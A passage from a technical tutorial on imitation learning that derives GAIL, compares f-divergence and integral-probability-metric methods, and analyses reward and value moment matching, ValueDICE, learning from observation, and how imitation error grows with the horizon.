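(ρ_π − ρ_E) · c − ρ_E · g(c) = ρ_π · c + ρ_E · log(1 − e^c)

Since c is negative, D = e^c lies between 0 and 1. Substituting D gives

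ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of Σ [ ρ_π · log D + ρ_E · log(1 − D) ]

This is the standard log-likelihood for a classifier in which D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the learner. (Many later papers reverse the labels.) The best classifier is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E).

To interpret the maximum, divide each occupancy measure by T to get probability distributions p_π and p_E, and let m be their average. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) under P. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

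JS(p_E, p_π) = ½ KL(p_E‖m) + ½ KL(p_π‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same and log 2 ≈ 0.693 when they do not overlap. Ho and Ermon define it without the factors of ½. With the best classifier, the objective equals T · (2 JS − 2 log 2), so the learner minimizes the divergence by making its behavior as hard as possible to tell from the expert's.

### The training loop

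GAIL starts with a randomly initialized policy network and classifier network, and repeats four steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the state-action pairs it visits.
2. The classifier takes one gradient step that raises the average of log D on the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's.
3. Each of the learner's pairs receives the cost log D(s, a), and the algorithm estimates the total cost that follows each action.
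4. The policy takes one step that lowers the expected total cost. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change at once. A term λ · Ent(π) can reward randomness.

In step 4 the classifier is fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An action that leads to states the expert never visits gets a high total cost, even if the action itself looks normal. Behavioral cloning cannot detect such actions.

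Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and with linear feature matching on nine simulated tasks. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Cloning | Linear features | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant, 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

The linear class was rich enough for the hopper, a one-legged robot, but on the ant it led to worse performance than random actions, which scored −70. GAIL did well on both, but on the Reacher task with four demonstrations it scored −67, compared with −11 for behavioral cloning and −4 for the expert.

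GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but not the amount of simulation. It used 25 million simulated state-action pairs on most of the larger tasks and 75 million on the humanoid, roughly as many as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward.

### Which methods are IPMs and which are f-divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

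D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[ f(P/Q) ]

A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so f(u) = sup over t { tu − f*(t) }. Applying this at every point turns the divergence into a search over test functions φ:

D_f(P‖Q) = sup over φ { E_P[φ] − E_Q[f*(φ)] }

The test function φ = f′(P/Q) maximizes this variational form of the f-divergence. An integral probability metric (IPM) has the same first term, E_P[φ], but its second term is E_Q[φ], and φ must come from a chosen class.

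In Ho and Ermon's framework, an IPM corresponds to a hard constraint on the cost function, as in apprenticeship learning. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that f-divergences also fit the framework. The penalty ψ(c) = E_π_E[ Σ_t (f*(c) − c) ] has D_f as its conjugate, by the same cancellation as in GAIL. An f-divergence therefore allows a wide range of cost functions but penalizes them.

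Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) independently developed a similar scheme, f-VIM, in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. The main adversarial methods, including f-VIM and those of Ghasemipour and colleagues, can be grouped as follows.

| Method | What it minimizes | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Linear feature matching | Largest gap over weighted sums of features | IPM |
| Kernel and Wasserstein methods | Largest gap over kernel or Lipschitz functions | IPM |
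| GAIL | JS(p_E, p_π), minus any entropy bonus | f-divergence |
| AIRL | KL(p_π‖p_E), the reverse KL | f-divergence |
| FAIRL | KL(p_E‖p_π), the forward KL | f-divergence |
| f-MAX and f-VIM | A chosen f-divergence | f-divergence |

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains the same classifier as GAIL but gives the learner the reward log(1 − D) − log D. With the best classifier, this reward equals log(p_E/p_π), and its average over the learner's behavior is −KL(p_π‖p_E). FAIRL, Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward-KL version, changes only the reward formula. Behavioral cloning with a logarithmic loss also minimizes a forward KL, but only between action probabilities at the expert's states.

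Total variation is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric (IPM). Its generator is f(u) = ½|u − 1|, and the conjugate is f*(t) = t when |t| ≤ ½, so the variational form is linear in the test functions, which are bounded. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that no other f-divergence is an IPM, apart from trivial cases and rescalings of total variation.

For the forward KL, f*(t) = e^(t−1), and its average is hard to estimate from a few samples. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a similar exponential may explain why ValueDICE, a KL-based method, does worse than cloning on several benchmarks. GAIL avoids the exponential because its loss contains only logarithms of classifier outputs.

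The choice between an IPM and an f-divergence also affects whether irrelevant differences count. Suppose the learner drives exactly like the expert but keeps the radio at volume 4, while the expert always has it at 3. An IPM over lane and collision features is zero, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum because the volume alone identifies the driver. An f-divergence depends on how easy a difference is to detect, whereas an IPM depends on how much the difference could matter under the rewards in its class.

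### From a small divergence to a small imitation gap

GAIL does control the reward moments, though less directly than an IPM. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derive the bound in two steps. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gap per step is at most twice the total variation distance TV. Pinsker's inequality then gives KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P, Q)². Because m is halfway between p_E and p_π, each is at distance TV/2 from it, so each KL term in the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at least TV²/2, and so is their average. Therefore TV ≤ √(2 JS), and

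J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T · TV(p_E, p_π) ≤ 2√2 · T · √JS(p_E, p_π)

Xu and colleagues use discounted rewards, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gets the same rate with half the constant because its rewards have a lower bound of 0. Pinsker's inequality also gives a bound of √2 · T · √KL for AIRL and FAIRL, which holds for either direction of the KL divergence.

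The bound holds for every reward between −1 and 1 without requiring a choice of moment class, but it shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. In an episode of 100 steps, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 28 points, and a divergence of 0.0001 allows up to 2.8.

The table compares three learners to show how much the conversion loses. Each matches the expert except for the difference in the first column, and all gaps are per step.

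| Difference from the expert | JS | Bound on the gap | Largest gap, any reward | Largest gap if the reward ignores the radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane on 55% of steps instead of 50% | 0.00125 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Collision on 1% of steps instead of none | 0.00348 | 0.167 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Different radio volume | 0.693 | 2.35 | 2 | 0 |

The bound is almost exact in the lane example, so no general bound in terms of JS can improve on the square-root rate. It is about eight times too large for the rare collisions, and for the radio it exceeds the largest possible gap.

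The conversion also assumes that the classifier is optimal, as *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) states. In practice, the classifier is a neural network of limited size, trained for a limited time, so its loss gives only a lower bound on the divergence. The learner may therefore be far from the expert even when the classifier cannot tell them apart.

Yet GAIL may depend on that limitation. Like total variation, the exact Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whether the learner passes the obstacle at ±0.9 or hits it at 0, so minimizing it would give the learner no reason to move from 0 to 0.9. But a neural network's output usually changes gradually between nearby positions, which gives the policy a direction in which to improve.

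For this reason, Xu and colleagues also analyze GAIL as if it minimized an IPM over the functions its network can represent. This is an approximation, since GAIL's loss contains logarithms, but it removes the square root. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in the network class plus a constant, and let B be the smallest possible sum of the absolute weights. The imitation gap is then at most B · T times the IPM. A larger network class can lower B but, as usual, this requires more samples. If the class contains only constant functions, the IPM is zero whatever the learner does.

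### Choosing between the two families

An f-divergence is attractive when it is unknown what the reward depends on. It reaches its minimum only when the learner's distribution equals the expert's, and training uses an ordinary classifier. The term f* also fixes the scale of the test function, which therefore does not need the explicit slope limit that Wasserstein methods impose.

The choice of f matters most when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. Ke and colleagues consider an expert that goes around an obstacle on either side and a learner whose actions follow a single bell curve. A simplified version has three positions, left, center and right, with the obstacle in the center. The expert passes on the left and on the right equally often, and hits the obstacle on 1 percent of drives. The learner can either always go left or choose among the three positions with equal probability.

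| Distance from the expert | Always left | Left, center or right equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | 0.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Total variation | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| IPM on the collision feature alone | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The first three distances are smaller for the policy that crashes on a third of its drives. Forward KL is infinite for a policy that never goes right. Reverse KL penalizes behavior that is rare for the expert, so it is lower for a policy that always goes left. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, their reverse-KL method likewise learned one of the expert's routes, while the forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon methods steered between them.

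The collision feature gives the clearest answer, but choosing it required knowing in advance that only collisions mattered. If the class also contained a feature for passing on the left, with the absolute weights summing to at most 1, the distances would be 0.51 and 0.32, and the IPM would favor the dangerous policy too.

On standard benchmarks, the direction of the KL divergence seems to matter much less. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that, with four demonstrations, behavioral cloning scored −62 on the half-cheetah task, compared with 8,043 for AIRL and 7,924 for FAIRL. Cloning and FAIRL both use forward KL, so the direction cannot explain the gap between them. They attribute the gap to matching the states that the expert visits as well as its actions, which IPMs over state-action pairs also do. They add that they could not determine from their tasks whether reverse KL is better when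 the expert has several distinct ways of acting.

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of divergence. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (2020) reports that a forward-KL method reached expert performance on the Ant task, but not when the two distributions were swapped in the variational bound. The swapped bound also requires choosing an output function for the classifier, and the theory barely constrains that choice.

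An IPM avoids these choices, and its error carries over to the imitation gap without a square root. It is better when the designer can name a class that contains the reward and leaves out differences like the radio volume. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that GAIL also benefits from a similar restriction. They added a gradient penalty, which pushes the classifier toward Lipschitz functions, and tested it on three control tasks with three random seeds. Moderate penalties of 0.1 or 1 worked better than no penalty or a penalty of 10.

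## Reward moments and value moments: three ways to write the imitation gap

In the matching game described so far, the learner and the expert each produce their own trajectories, and a test function scores one step at a time. This game doesn't work for a learner that has only recordings of the expert, because it requires the learner to run its policy. It also gives a learner that can question the expert no way to use the answers. Swamy and colleagues cover both cases by rewriting the imitation gap in terms of action values, which score an action by the total expected reward from that step on.

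### The performance difference lemma

The rewriting rests on an identity that Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, trace to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002):

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π_E[ Σ_t A_t^π(s_t, a_t) ]

The gap is the total advantage of the expert's actions, at the states the expert visits, when the learner's own value functions do the scoring. To prove it, note that Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t plus the expected value of V_{t+1}^π(s_{t+1}), with V_{T+1}^π = 0. In expectation over the expert's trajectories, therefore,

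Σ_t A_t^π(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t [ r(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}^π(s_{t+1}) − V_t^π(s_t) ] = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V_1^π(s_1)

All the intermediate values cancel. The expected sum of rewards is J(π_E), and the expected value of V_1^π(s_1) is J(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states. Exchanging the two policies gives a second version, which uses the learner's states and the expert's values:

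J(π_E) − J(π) = −E_π[ Σ_t A_t^π_E(s_t, a_t) ]

On the road beside the ditch from the earlier example, a wrong action ends the drive. If the expert never errs and the learner errs 1 percent of the time, the three formulas give the same total imitation gap but spread it differently over the 100 steps.

| Formula | Step 1 | Step 50 | Step 100 | All 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward | 0.010 | 0.395 | 0.634 | 37.2 |
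| Lemma at the expert's states | 0.634 | 0.401 | 0.010 | 37.2 |
| Lemma at the learner's states | 1.000 | 0.312 | 0.004 | 37.2 |

The difference in reward grows over the episode because a learner that has crashed keeps missing points. Both versions of the lemma count the loss from a mistake at the step where the mistake happens. If the expert would drive the rest of the way, a crash at step 1 loses 100 points, so a 1 percent risk of crashing is an expected loss of 1 point. The learner can expect only about 63 points after a correct first action, so under its own values the same risk is an expected loss of about 0.63 points.

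### Three payoff functions

The true reward and its action values are unknown, so each formula becomes an objective in the usual way: replace the unknown function with the worst member of a class that contains it. Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) when π picks the action. Since V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π), an advantage is a difference between two values of a single function at a single state. Swamy and colleagues define the payoffs as

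U₁(π, f) = (1/T) { E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π_E[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] }

U₂(π, f) = (1/T) E_π_E[ Σ_t ( f(s_t, π) − f(s_t, a_t) ) ]

U₃(π, f) = (1/T) E_π[ Σ_t ( f(s_t, a_t) − f(s_t, π_E) ) ]

The learner minimizes and the opponent maximizes, so f acts as a cost. The sign makes no difference, because the classes contain the negative of each member. U₁ is the earlier game and matches reward moments. U₂ matches off-policy value moments, where "off-policy" means that the data come from a policy other than the learner's. U₃ matches on-policy value moments. (As before, the state includes the time step.)

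Dividing by T turns each total into an average per step. Swamy and colleagues also divide reward functions, which take values between −1 and 1, by 2, and action-value functions, which take values between −T and T, by 2T. Every payoff then lies between −1 and 1. Converting a payoff back into reward means multiplying it by 2T for U₁ and by 2T² for U₂ and U₃. The 37.2-point gap beside the ditch is a payoff of 0.186 in U₁ with the true reward as the test function, and 0.00186 in U₂ or U₃ with the true action values. This difference in scale is why the bounds for the three objectives grow differently with the horizon.

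In U₂ the expert takes all the actions, and the learner only proposes an action at each recorded state without carrying it out. In U₃ the learner acts, and an interactive expert states what it would have done. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects data this way.

| | Reward moments (U₁) | Off-policy value moments (U₂) | On-policy value moments (U₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
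| States sampled | The expert's and the learner's | The expert's | The learner's |
| Who acts | Each policy in its own runs | The expert; the learner only proposes | The learner; the expert only advises |
| What the test functions must represent | The reward | The action values of every policy the learner might play | The expert's action values |
| Runs in the environment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Queries to the expert | No | No | Yes |
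| Earlier methods | Feature matching, GAIL | Behavioral cloning, ValueDICE | DAgger |

Behavioral cloning belongs with U₂ because, when the test functions can take any values between −½ and ½, the largest U₂ is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions at the expert's states. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this distance is the learner's error rate on the recordings. Restricting the test functions to a smaller class of actual value functions weights errors by how much they change the value. A wrong action on the wide road, where the car stays on course, changes the value by 1 point, but a wrong action beside the ditch can change it by 100.

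The table leaves out some richer forms of access. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) lists two. In value-feedback methods such as AggreVaTe, the learner observes the expert's value for an action. In reinforcement learning with expert advice, the learner can query the expert and also sees the reward. An expert who only names an action provides much less information, since the learner still has to find out how much the choice matters. U₃ handles this uncertainty by letting the opponent pick the worst value function in the class.

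### Why the off-policy class is the largest

One reward function produces a different action-value function for each policy. At the start of the road beside the ditch, the value of a correct action is 100 if the expert drives afterwards, 63.4 if the driver errs 1 percent of the time, and 10.0 if the driver errs 10 percent of the time. A class for U₂ needs all of these functions, as well as those of drivers who err more often on some stretches than on others. A class for U₃ needs only the expert's function for each candidate reward. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, the class for U₃ is a subset of the class for U₂.

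Both value classes also encode the dynamics. The wide road and the road beside the ditch give the same reward for each step of proper driving, but their action values differ. A designer who can list everything the reward depends on may therefore know little about the action values. Recordings of an expert who never errs do not help, because they are identical on the two roads.

To make the problem manageable, Moulin and colleagues assume an environment in which every policy's action values are weighted sums of known features φ(s, a). The opponent's best weights in U₂ then come from a single vector, the average of φ(s_t, a_t) − φ(s_t, π) over the recordings. This is feature matching with the states held fixed. Moulin and colleagues also show that removing the entropy term and the penalty on rewards from IQ-Learn, an earlier offline method, gives the same objective as theirs.

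Viano and colleagues object that requiring the value class to contain the values of all the learner's policies restricts the dynamics of the environment. Their algorithm, OVI, uses the on-policy form and assumes only that the class contains the expert's value function. In U₃, the sampled states still change whenever the policy changes. OVI avoids this difficulty by learning the policy one time step at a time, so the earlier steps are already fixed when it collects states for the next one.

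### Turning an IPM into an offline objective

U₂ also follows from the IPM between occupancy measures, by a change of variables. For any test function f, choose v so that

f = v − B^π v, where (B^π v)(s_t, a_t) = E[ v(s_{t+1}, π) ]

The expectation is over the next state that the environment produces, and v is zero after step T. Such a v always exists, because it is the action-value function that the learner would have if f were the reward. Along the learner's own trajectories, each term cancels against the next, which leaves only the start:

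E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] = E[ v(s_1, π) ]

Along the expert's trajectories, the cancellation is incomplete because the expert picks the actions while B^π uses the learner's:

E_π_E[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] = E_π_E[ Σ_t ( v(s_t, a_t) − v(s_{t+1}, π) ) ]

Both policies have the same starting states, so v(s_1, π) supplies the one term missing from the sum of v(s_t, π) over all steps. Subtracting gives

E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π_E[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] = E_π_E[ Σ_t ( v(s_t, π) − v(s_t, a_t) ) ] = T · U₂(π, v)

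Only the left side requires runs of the learner, but the right side still depends on the environment through v. Computing v from f requires knowing what happens after the learner's actions, including in states the expert never reached. An offline method skips that computation and lets the opponent choose v from a fixed class.

Swamy and colleagues use the same letter for the class of v as for the class of f, but the largest values of the two sides agree only if v ranges over exactly the action values that the rewards in F produce under the current policy. A fixed class that covers every policy is larger, so the opponent can pick a v that fits no reward in F under the actual dynamics. On the wide road, for example, it can treat every wrong action as if the car had gone into a ditch. The bound on the imitation gap still holds, but it may greatly overestimate the gap.

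### ValueDICE and its exponential

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used this substitution in ValueDICE. They start from the reverse KL divergence between the normalized occupancy measures p_π and p_E, which they write in the Donsker-Varadhan form:

KL(p_π‖p_E) = sup over x { E_p_π[x] − log E_p_E[e^x] }

Kostrikov and colleagues use a discount factor γ, which multiplies the next value in B^π. Setting x = ν − B^π ν makes the first term collapse to the starting states:

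KL(p_π‖p_E) = sup over ν { (1 − γ) E[ν(s_1, π)] − log E_p_E[ exp(ν(s, a) − B^π ν(s, a)) ] }

The learner can estimate both terms from recordings. The optimal x is log(p_π/p_E), up to a constant, so ν is the action-value function with that log ratio as the cost. The learner can lower ν directly, whereas GAIL needs a separate reinforcement learning step.

The drawback of the exponential form is that small batches give biased estimates. Suppose x equals 10 at 1 percent of the expert's state-action pairs and 0 at the rest. The correct value of log E[e^x] is about 5.4. A batch of ten pairs usually contains none of the rare ones, so the estimate is usually 0, and the average estimate over many batches is only about 0.74. The plain average of x is 0.1, and batches of ten get that right on average. B^π ν adds a second bias because it averages over next states inside the exponential, while a recording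 contains only one next state for each pair. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) stress in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that gradients computed on small batches are always biased for this objective. U₂, on which Swamy and colleagues base their algorithm AdVIL, is linear in v and avoids both biases.

It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues tried a standard correction, which made almost no difference. In their experiments, ValueDICE outperformed cloning with one expert trajectory and no further interaction. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reproduced that result, but found that cloning also came close to the expert with a deterministic policy and weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting. I read this as evidence that regularization explains much of ValueDICE's advantage over cloning.

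Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect similar results. The offline objective uses only the expert's states, so it does not constrain the policy elsewhere. In a small discrete problem with γ = 0, the cloning solution is one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions. They could not prove the same for γ > 0, but they did prove that cloning is the only optimal solution for offline matching of occupancy measures under total variation, given a finite horizon and one expert trajectory.

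ValueDICE did worse than GAIL and DAC when Li and colleagues removed some state-action pairs from the expert trajectory, and the algebra suggests why. In a complete recording, the next state of one pair is the current state of the following pair, so the ν terms combine into comparisons between the learner's action and the expert's in the same state. If the following pair is missing, ν at the next state has no recorded expert action to be compared with.

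When the learner can run its policy, Kostrikov and colleagues mix a small share of the learner's stored experience into both p_π and p_E. Mixing supplies values for states outside the recordings and keeps the expert's policy optimal. Sun and colleagues object that mixing changes the matching problem. This matters most when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, because the best policy it can represent may then depend on the mixture.

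### Mixed moments

Value functions can also serve as test functions in U₁. The learner's average advantage over itself is zero, so subtracting it from the lemma changes nothing. Rearranging the terms gives

J(π_E) − J(π) = { E_π_E[ Σ_t Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) ] } − { E_π_E[ Σ_t V_t^π(s_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t V_t^π(s_t) ] }

Each pair of braces contains the difference between the two policies' totals, each taken from that policy's own runs. Matching these mixed moments requires both runs in the environment and a large value class, but Swamy and colleagues find that it gives no better guarantee. They think the idea could be useful when the expert's actions are missing.

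Another variant splits an action value into the rewards of the next few steps and the value of what follows. The opponent picks a reward function for the near part and a value function for the rest. If the near part covers the whole episode, the opponent needs only reward functions, which may help when rewards are sparse and easy to describe. In the off-policy case, the learner can then work backward from the last step of the expert's trajectories, but it ends up with a separate policy for each step. This backward order doesn't work in the on-policy case, because the states at each step depend on the policies for the earlier ones.

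### Learning from states without actions

A video of a person driving shows where the car goes but not what the driver does with the pedals. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this setting, in which the demonstrations contain only states. U₂ can't be computed here because it compares the learner's actions with recorded ones. U₁ can still be used if the reward depends only on states.

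One workaround is to train an inverse model, which guesses the action from two successive states, and then to imitate the guesses. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, point out that the right guess depends on who was acting. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

Suppose gentle braking leads to s′ with probability 0.9 and hard braking with probability 0.3. A model trained on data from a learner that brakes gently half the time and hard half the time assigns probability 0.75 to gentle braking given s′, even if the expert always brakes hard.

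Sun, Vemula and colleagues instead match states directly in an algorithm called FAIL (Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning). They assume that the only reward comes at the end and depends on the final state. The expert's value for taking action a in state s is then the expected value of the next state, E[V_{t+1}^π_E(s′)]. Comparing two actions therefore means comparing the next states they lead to, so the test functions need to depend only on states.

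FAIL learns one policy per time step, starting from the first. With the earlier policies fixed, the game at step t is

min over π_t, max over f in F_{t+1}: E_learner[ f(s_{t+1}) ] − E_expert[ f(s_{t+1}) ]

where F_{t+1} contains the expert's value function V_{t+1}^π_E. To estimate the first term, the learner follows its earlier policies to step t, takes one of the K available actions at random, and records the next state. It weights each sample by K · π_t(a|s), so that a single set of samples serves for every candidate π_t.

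However, the expert's next states in the recordings follow from the expert's own states, not the learner's. Suppose F_t records only the lane, while F_{t+1} also records whether the car has stopped. The learner can match the lanes at step t but arrive much too fast, and then even the expert's action won't match the stops at step t + 1. Trying to reduce that mismatch may also make the learner steer badly, whether or not stopping affects the reward. To avoid this, F_t must contain, for every g in F_{t+1}, the function that gives the expected value of g after one expert action. Sun, Vemula and colleagues call the largest error in approximating these functions with functions in F_t the inherent Bellman error, ε_be. For a total reward between 0 and 1 and a per-step matching error of ε, they bound the imitation gap by T²(ε_be + ε), using an average version of ε_be.

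An interactive expert removes the problem by taking over for one step from a state the learner has reached. The learner sees the resulting state but not the action. This is U₃ with states in place of action labels, and the bound falls to Tε. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) takes another approach, which needs no interactive expert and assumes that the environment has a linear structure instead of assuming that the learner's classes contain the expert's policy and value function.

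In simulation, Sun, Vemula and colleagues compared FAIL with a version of GAIL that uses only states. FAIL did better on a reaching task with frequent rewards, and much better on two tasks with a reward only for reaching the target. GAIL did better in some of the tests on a swimming task, which had 100 steps instead of 50. They attribute FAIL's success to matching each time step separately, since a policy that visits the right places in the wrong order has the same average state distribution as the expert. Matching each step separately probably hurts on long tasks, because FAIL has to learn a policy for each step, whereas GAIL trains a single policy on all the data.

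## How errors grow with the horizon, and when mistakes can be undone

A learner has limited data and training time, so it never solves its matching game exactly, and some test function will still separate it slightly from the expert. Swamy and colleagues worked out how much reward the learner can lose because of this remaining difference. The lost reward grows at most in proportion to the horizon T for reward moments and to T² for off-policy value moments. For on-policy value moments, it depends on how quickly the expert could recover from a wrong action.

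### Upper bounds for a game solved to accuracy ε

The payoffs U₁, U₂ and U₃ lie between −1 and 1 and are zero when the learner plays the expert's policy. A policy π solves a game to accuracy ε if no test function gives a payoff above ε against it.

Swamy and colleagues start from an approximate equilibrium, a pair (π, f) in which neither player can gain more than ε/2 by changing its own choice. This implies the condition above if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy (realizability). The learner could then bring the payoff to zero by switching to the expert's policy, so U(π, f) is at most ε/2. The opponent could add at most another ε/2 by switching to a better test function, so the payoff against π is at most ε for any test function.

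For reward moments, consider the test function −r/2, where r is the true reward. Its payoff is the imitation gap divided by 2T, so

J(π_E) − J(π) = 2T · U₁(π, −r/2) ≤ 2εT

For off-policy value moments, the relevant test function is −Q^π/2T. By the performance difference lemma at the expert's states,

J(π_E) − J(π) = 2T² · U₂(π, −Q^π/2T) ≤ 2εT²

The extra factor of T comes from dividing action values by 2T and rewards only by 2.

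The third bound involves the recoverability constant H, which limits how much one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. U₃ compares the expert's values for two choices in the same state, so it can never exceed H/2T. Swamy and colleagues measure accuracy in this game as a fraction of that maximum. Accuracy ε therefore means a payoff of at most εH/2T, and the lemma at the learner's states gives

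J(π_E) − J(π) = 2T² · U₃(π, −Q^π_E/2T) ≤ 2T² · εH/2T = εHT

The bound is linear in the horizon T when H is 1, as for reward moments, and quadratic when H is close to T, as for off-policy value moments.

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner chooses a different action on a share q of the steps in its own runs, the payoff in the on-policy game is at most q · H/2T. The fraction ε is therefore at most q, the learner's error rate on its own trajectories.

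None of the three proofs depends on the training algorithm or the number of states, so the bounds hold for every method that fits one of the games, including methods for continuous state spaces. The mixed moments from the previous section have an upper bound of 4εT², so they offer no better guarantee than off-policy values.

### CLIFF and the lower bounds

Swamy and colleagues use an environment called CLIFF to show that the quadratic upper bound isn't just the result of a loose proof. A driver starts in state s₀ and can stay on the road with action a₁ or go over the edge with action a₂, which leads to a state s_x that the driver can't leave. The reward is −1 for taking a₂, −1 for each step in s_x, and 0 otherwise, so an expert who never takes a₂ scores 0.

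Suppose the learner takes a₂ with probability p at the first step and otherwise drives perfectly. The resulting fall loses one point on each of the T steps, so the imitation gap is pT. Let the moment class contain only multiples of the true reward, or of its action values, up to the permitted size. The reward payoff is then pT/(2T) = p/2. In the off-policy game, the learner's proposals differ from the expert's actions only at the first step, where the difference in value is T points, so the payoff is pT/(2T²) = p/(2T).

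The lower bounds come from choosing p as large as the accuracy allows, up to a constant:

- In the reward game, p = ε gives a payoff of ε/2 and a gap of εT.
- In the off-policy game, p = εT also gives a payoff of ε/2, but the gap is εT².

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first learner falls off the cliff on 0.1 percent of drives and the second on 10 percent. Their gaps are 0.1 and 10 points. Both constructions use only half of the allowed payoff, and doubling p gives gaps of 0.2 and 20, which equal the upper bounds.

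For the on-policy game, Swamy and colleagues reuse the first construction and obtain a lower bound of εT, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of H. A small change to CLIFF gives a lower bound that matches. In the changed version, a car that falls loses H points in total and then returns to the road. A learner that falls with probability εT at the first step has a payoff of εT · H/2T² = εH/2T, the largest that accuracy ε allows, and its imitation gap is εHT. So the upper bound is also tight for on-policy value moments, at least while εT is below 1.

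| Moments matched | Upper bound | Published lower bound | Upper, T = 100 and ε = 0.001 | Lower, T = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2εT | εT | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Off-policy value | 2εT² | εT² | 20 | 10 |
| On-policy value | εHT | εT | 0.1 · H | 0.1 |

### One policy in three games

Matching reward moments appears a hundred times better than matching off-policy values in this table only because the comparison assumes that both learners reach the same ε, which is a different quantity in each game. The difference disappears if we hold the policy fixed. For example, in CLIFF with T = 100, a learner that falls at the first step on 10 percent of drives has a true gap of 10 points.

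| | Reward moments | Off-policy value moments | On-policy value moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Largest possible payoff | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy ε | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Bound on the gap | 2εT = 10 | 2εT² = 10 | εHT = 10 |

All three bounds equal the true gap, but they differ in how small the payoff must be. To guarantee a loss of at most one point over 100 steps, the learner must bring the payoff below 0.005 in the reward game and below 0.00005 in the off-policy game. In CLIFF, both conditions mean that the learner falls on at most 1 percent of drives.

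Which condition is easier to meet depends on the number of demonstrations, the amount of simulation and the difficulty of the search for a policy, and ε measures none of these. Reward matching would have the better bound if some source of error had the same size in both payoffs, but there is no general reason to expect that. Foster and colleagues, who count demonstrations instead, find settings in which even an interactive expert cannot improve on cloning's dependence on the horizon. The bounds in ε therefore do not show which method needs less data or computation, but a designer can use them to decide how strict the stopping criterion must be in each game.

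### Cloning and its error rate

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the quadratic bound for cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, before the moment-matching framework existed. If a clone errs on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the gap between its expected total cost and the expert's over T steps is at most εT². In the moment-matching framework, this is the off-policy bound for the largest possible class of test functions, for which the payoff is the error rate.

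An error rate doesn't show where the errors happen or how many points each one loses, so the bound has to cover the worst case. Suppose a clone errs on 0.1 percent of the expert's states over a horizon of 100, which makes the bound 10 points. On the wide road from the earlier sections, where a wrong action loses one point, the clone loses 0.1 points. On the road beside the ditch, it loses about 4.9 points if it errs equally often at every step. In CLIFF, it loses the full 10 points if it makes all of its errors at the first step, which puts the error rate at that step at 10 percent.

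Compounding doesn't require a cliff. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a classifier predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. The classifier errs with probability ε when it receives the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/4ε + 1/2

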